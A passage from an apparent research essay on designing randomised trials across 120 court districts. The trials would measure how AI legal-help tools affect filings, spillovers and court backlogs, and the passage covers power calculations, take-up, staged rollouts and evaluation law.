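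Uneven access across districts makes the average for users noisier, because people in the same district are affected by the same local events, such as a new judge or a factory closure. Take two districts with 100 interviewed people each. If half of the people in each have the tool, both districts count equally in the average for users. If the shares are 25% and 75%, three quarters of the users live in one district, so its local events count three times as much as the other's. The variance from local events is then 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625 times that of a single district, compared with 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 when the shares are equal. The uneven split therefore raises this variance by 25% for the same number of users.

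For the spillover on people without the tool, Baird and colleagues' formula for the variance of the estimate, in squared standard deviations of the outcome, is

[nρ(1/f + 1/ψ) + (1 − ρ)(1/(qf) + 1/ψ)] / (nC)

C is the number of districts, and n is the number of people interviewed in each. The share of districts with the tool is f, and the share without it is ψ. In districts with the tool, q is the share of interviewees who lack access, and ρ is the correlation between people in the same district. Only 20% of households in these districts lack access, but the researchers can set q at one half because they choose whom to interview.

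With 120 districts split equally, 100 interviews in each and a correlation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.046 standard deviations. Trials are commonly designed to have an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% significance level, which requires an effect of at least 2.8 standard errors. The smallest detectable spillover is therefore 0.13 standard deviations, or about 6 percentage points if 30% of people without the tool would normally get what they are owed.

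Ten times as many interviews per district would reduce the 0.13 only to 0.12, because extra interviews can't average out chance differences that affect the whole district. Doubling the number of districts would reduce it to 0.09.

In a design with one saturation, the best share of districts to leave untreated is between 41% and 50%, depending on the correlation, because untreated districts serve as the comparison both for people with the tool and for their neighbours without it. Researchers often leave only a third untreated, since there are three kinds of people to compare, but the World Bank's *Power Calculation Software for Randomized Saturation Experiments*, a post by one of Baird's co-authors, warns that this is never the best choice. For the trial described here, the formula gives 48%, or 58 districts, so an even split between treated and untreated districts would lose almost no statistical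 power.

Baird and colleagues also calculated standard errors for the French job-placement design, which has five saturations. For 100 groups of 10 people and a correlation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.113 for treated people and 0.120 for their untreated neighbours, compared with 0.097 for both in the best design with one saturation. To match that precision, the French design would need about 36% more groups for the treated estimate and 53% more for the untreated one.

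A compromise design leaves 28% of groups untreated, puts 33% at a saturation of 21%, and puts 39% at 88%. This increases the standard errors by only 7% to 13%. There is a good case for using a similar design in courts, because delays may stay small until spare capacity runs out. But it would leave about 34 untreated courts to compare with 47 at the high saturation, and even 60 of each would be a small sample.

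### What 120 districts can detect

For a court-level outcome such as time to decision, each district supplies one number, however many cases it hears. With 60 districts in each arm, the standard error of the difference is

√(1/60 + 1/60) = √(4/120) = 0.18 standard deviations

and the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.18, or 0.51 standard deviations. If the average time to decision varies between districts with a standard deviation of 30 days, the trial would probably miss a delay of less than 15 days.

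Adjusting for past records can reduce the smallest detectable effect, because most differences between courts last from year to year. If past caseload explains 80% of the variance, 20% remains as noise, and the smallest detectable effect falls from 0.51 to 0.51 × √0.2, or 0.23 standard deviations, which is about 7 days in the example.

Past caseload may not explain as much as 80% of the variance. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* reports that the share of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party in the 89 main US federal districts stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% every year from 2005 to 2022. But this figure combines all the districts, and single districts presumably vary more. The share has also risen since 2022, and if it rose faster in some districts than others, older records will be less predictive. If past caseload explains only half of the variance,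 the smallest detectable effect is 0.36. Courts have no past records of how accurate their decisions were, so the researchers would need to audit some cases from before the study.

A stricter significance threshold would also require a larger trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. Without a larger trial, this raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.65 and the smallest detectable delay from 0.23 to 0.30 standard deviations. The stricter threshold is sensible for claims that a tool works, but makes less sense for a check on harm, where missing a real delay may be worse than a false alarm.

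### No district without a chatbot

People in all 120 districts can already ask a free chatbot for legal help. In the JUSTICE survey, 233 of the 1,428 people with a dispute (16%) had done so. The share is probably much higher among people who write their own court papers, given the signs of AI drafting in Californian complaints.

Researchers can't remove these chatbots, but they can encourage more people to use AI in some districts, for example with letters and notices in court buildings. Suppose that 35% of people with a dispute use AI in ordinary districts and 50% do in encouraged ones. If the court's outcome Z changes in proportion to use,

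Z(0.50) − Z(0.35) = 0.15 × [Z(1) − Z(0)]

so the trial would measure only 15% of the full-adoption effect. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* explains what this does to the sample. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in use between the two arms. Here that is 1/0.15², or about 44 times as many districts as in a trial that compares full use with none. Instead of 120 districts, the researchers would need about 5,300, and the United States has only around 3,100 counties. With 120 districts and good past records, they could detect a full-adoption effect only if it were at least 1.5 standard deviations, or 46 days in the example.

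A 15-point difference is not a pessimistic guess, since only 17% of patients used the chatbot offered by Chen and colleagues. The difference could also shrink during the trial. If use grows to 45% in ordinary districts and 55% in encouraged ones, the multiple rises from 44 to 100. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, warns in its guides to power calculations that overly optimistic assumptions about take-up can leave a study severely underpowered.

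A trial loses less power when the people who respond to encouragement are those with the largest effects. In the World Bank's example, a trial with a 99.7% chance of detecting an effect at full take-up has a 64.7% chance at half take-up, but a 90.4% chance if the people who gain most are exactly the ones who sign up. A trial measuring a court's workload could benefit in this way if the letters mainly reached people who had never thought of suing. But the letters could just as easily reach people who would have sued anyway and now file a neater form.

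Linearity is also a strong assumption. AI-written claims may have had most of their effect on how judges read a complaint before use reached 35%, and a serious backlog may begin only at 70%. A trial between 35% and 50% use would show neither effect. The extra users may also differ from the people who never respond. In both the Chinese hospital and the British survey, AI users were more likely to be young, male and employed, so full adoption would bring in a different group of people.

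The trial could measure the effect of increasing AI use from its current level. Baird and colleagues note that researchers can do this when every group already has some treated people. Nobody can now choose a world without chatbots, so a court deciding whether to promote an AI tool on its website might well prefer to know the effect of raising use from 35% to 50%. The trial would still need many districts to detect that effect, but it wouldn't have to extrapolate to zero use.

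Paying people to avoid AI is unlikely to work. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to repeat an earlier trial in which software developers worked on some tasks with AI and on others without it. More developers refused to take part this time because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR concluded that its data didn't reliably show how much AI sped people up. A tenant facing eviction has a much stronger reason to break the rules than a developer who risks losing only time, and it would be wrong for researchers to ask tenants to go without help.

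### Three ways to recover a comparison

A trial can still have an arm with no access if it tests something that people can't get elsewhere. A free chatbot can draft a complaint, but it can't normally look up the court's own record of the case, check the draft against it and file the result. If the new tool can, the trial compares people who have both the tool and ordinary chatbots with people who have only the chatbots. It measures the added effect of a tool that courts can still decide whether to allow, but little of the effect AI has already had on them. A company could run the trial before it releases the tool.

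Courts could also connect the tool to their filing systems in stages, starting with 60 randomly chosen districts in the first year and adding the other 60 two years later. This is easier to justify than permanently refusing some districts, because every district eventually gets the tool and technical staff may not be able to connect all 120 at once anyway. But the comparison ends after two years, so it would miss slower changes, such as a legislature funding more judges.

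The third option depends on the companies that run the chatbots. They could switch on a function, such as filling in court forms, in some districts before others, and report how many people in each district used it. Online platforms already run experiments like this. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes how LinkedIn measures whether a change for readers affects the people who write posts. LinkedIn groups each writer with the readers who see that writer's posts most, and gives the whole group the same version.

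These groups overlap because most people read more than one writer. In an earlier version of the method, about 30% of the contact between writers and readers crossed between the two arms. Discarding the 85% of writers with the worst overlap barely helped, because their readers still saw the remaining writers' posts. Removing the worst-affected writers a few at a time, and reassigning their readers along the way, cut the figure to under 10%. Su and Yan still had to correct their estimates for the remaining overlap.

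Court districts overlap less, since people usually can't choose where to sue their landlord. But a debt collector may have cases in all 120 districts. If it responds to better-defended cases by suing less everywhere, filings will fall in the comparison districts too, and the trial will understate the change. LinkedIn leaves out its most connected accounts, but a court trial could hardly leave out large debt collectors. It could instead report separately on cases involving local landlords and lenders, who have no reason to react in other districts.

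### Will the model be out of date?

A trial that collected filings for two years and waited another year for the last cases to finish would report on a tool that nobody uses any more. In *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, Hanney (2026) expects this to happen to hundreds of trials now under way in poorer countries, whose results may appear five years later. METR's work suggests that even the direction of a result can go out of date. In its first trial, with tools from early 2025, AI made experienced developers 19% slower. Among those who also took part in the later trial, AI made work an estimated 18% faster, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the missing tasks made AI look less useful than it was.

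This is a serious problem for estimates of how many hours a tool saves, but less so for estimates of how courts respond, because the number of judges and the time they need for a hearing don't change with each new model. Suppose the trial finds that the tool raised filings by 10% and that decisions took 8 days longer as a result. If a better model raised filings by 15%, a court administrator could expect a delay of about 12 days, or more if the courts were close to capacity. The prediction would fail if the new model also made filings much longer, so the trial should record their length as well as their number.

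It would be better to release each update to the tool in all 60 districts on the same day, and record the date, than to keep one model version for the whole study. The 2026 guidelines recommend fixing the version, which is good advice for a short laboratory trial. Over two years, though, the tool would become increasingly outdated, and many people would go back to a free chatbot. With updates, the result would describe a tool that its developer keeps up to date, which is what courts would have to deal with.

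### What no trial of districts can reach

Some of the largest effects of AI could reach every district at once. If people stop hiring lawyers for small cases, law firms may close, fewer students may study law, and a legislature may rewrite the rules for the whole state. Hanney argues that the biggest economic questions about AI are of this kind, such as which industries will still provide jobs in poor countries. He thinks answering them requires scenario planning and models of whole economies. Economists should be willing to publish ideas they are only 70% or 80% confident in, because otherwise people who know less about economics will dominate the debate.

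Hanney is right that randomising districts can't answer such questions, just as it couldn't have measured the effect of the Kenyan teachers' strike. But a model of the whole legal system also needs estimates, such as how many more people sue when drafting a claim becomes free, and how much longer everyone then waits. Without a trial, the modeller would have to guess these or take them from before-and-after comparisons, which can't separate the effects of AI from those of the economy. Hanney also supports trials of AI tools, and objects mainly to the lack of other work.

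Trials and models can also check each other. If a model of the state's courts can't reproduce the delays in the 60 districts that have the tool, there is little reason to trust its forecast for a change in the law.

### Is a court's backlog the developer's problem?

A developer could reasonably say that it isn't responsible for court backlogs. Legislatures decide how many judges to pay for. If a tool helps people bring valid claims and the courts can't cope, the fault lies with courts that relied on people giving up. Nobody held the makers of word processors responsible for longer contracts. A backlog also has many causes, including rival chatbots, so no company could work out its own share. Holding developers responsible might lead them to refuse to help with legal problems, which would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer.

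Most of this is persuasive as an argument about blame, and each extra valid claim shouldn't be treated as damage done by a chatbot. But the developer can have a duty to measure an effect without having a duty to pay for it. Only the developer can release a function district by district and count its users in each, and both take little extra work for a company that already tests small changes to its product. If it releases the function everywhere on one day, no one can compare districts that have it with districts that don't. It would be reasonable for the developer to provide the staged release and the counts, the court to provide its records, and the legislature to decide what to do about any delays.

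A developer's responsibility also grows with its control. A company that sells a tool that automatically files claims knows someone will have to read them, while a company whose general chatbot occasionally explains a lease has much less influence over what the user does next.

### Who could require or run the trial

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that American governments need few new legal powers to test AI properly. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires federal agencies to list their most important questions and plan studies to answer them. An older law requires agencies to set goals and report results, and procurement rules let them test products before buying. In 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions before using it and to monitor it afterwards.

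Agencies have made little use of these powers for AI. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications that affected people's rights in 2024, but its 2025 evaluation plan doesn't mention AI. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. A central government office that had completed over 120 evaluations since 2015 no longer exists. Buyers may also sign away the right to test. Ho and colleagues describe a leading law school that nearly accepted a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. They want lawmakers to make such terms unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects rights or safety.

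Ho and colleagues are right that randomised trials measure cause and effect, which benchmarks, attempts to break a system, impact assessments and audits don't. One trial in Colorado tested an AI assistant for staff who gather facts on benefit claims. The staff liked it, and it may have made their decisions more consistent, but it didn't save time. Ho and colleagues rate the scope of randomised trials as broad, but a trial that randomises individual staff or claims can miss effects on a shared queue.

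Federal evaluation law would not require the trial in 120 districts, because it covers federal agencies, not state courts. It could support a similar trial at the Social Security Administration, which decides disability claims and aims to cut the average time for an initial decision to 215 days. The agency's plan relies on automation to reduce backlogs but, according to Ho and colleagues, includes little about how the agency will measure the accuracy of the automated parts. A trial across its offices could measure both speed and accuracy, and include claimants who don't use AI.

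A legal-help tool can't file claims directly in state courts without a connection to the electronic filing system. Court administrators who control that system could grant the connection on condition that the developer releases the tool to districts in a random order, reports its users in each and allows independent researchers to publish the results. They couldn't impose these conditions on chatbots that only draft text for people to file themselves, so testing those would still depend on the developer's cooperation.

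Few state courts could pay for 27,600 survey contacts and 6,000 audited cases. Ho and colleagues propose a charitable fund for AI evaluation and an independent organisation to run the studies. Their model is MDRC, which the Ford Foundation and federal agencies set up in the 1970s to test social programmes with randomised trials. Independence is important because the developer would like to report that more people got what they were owed, and a court asking for a larger budget would like to report a delay.
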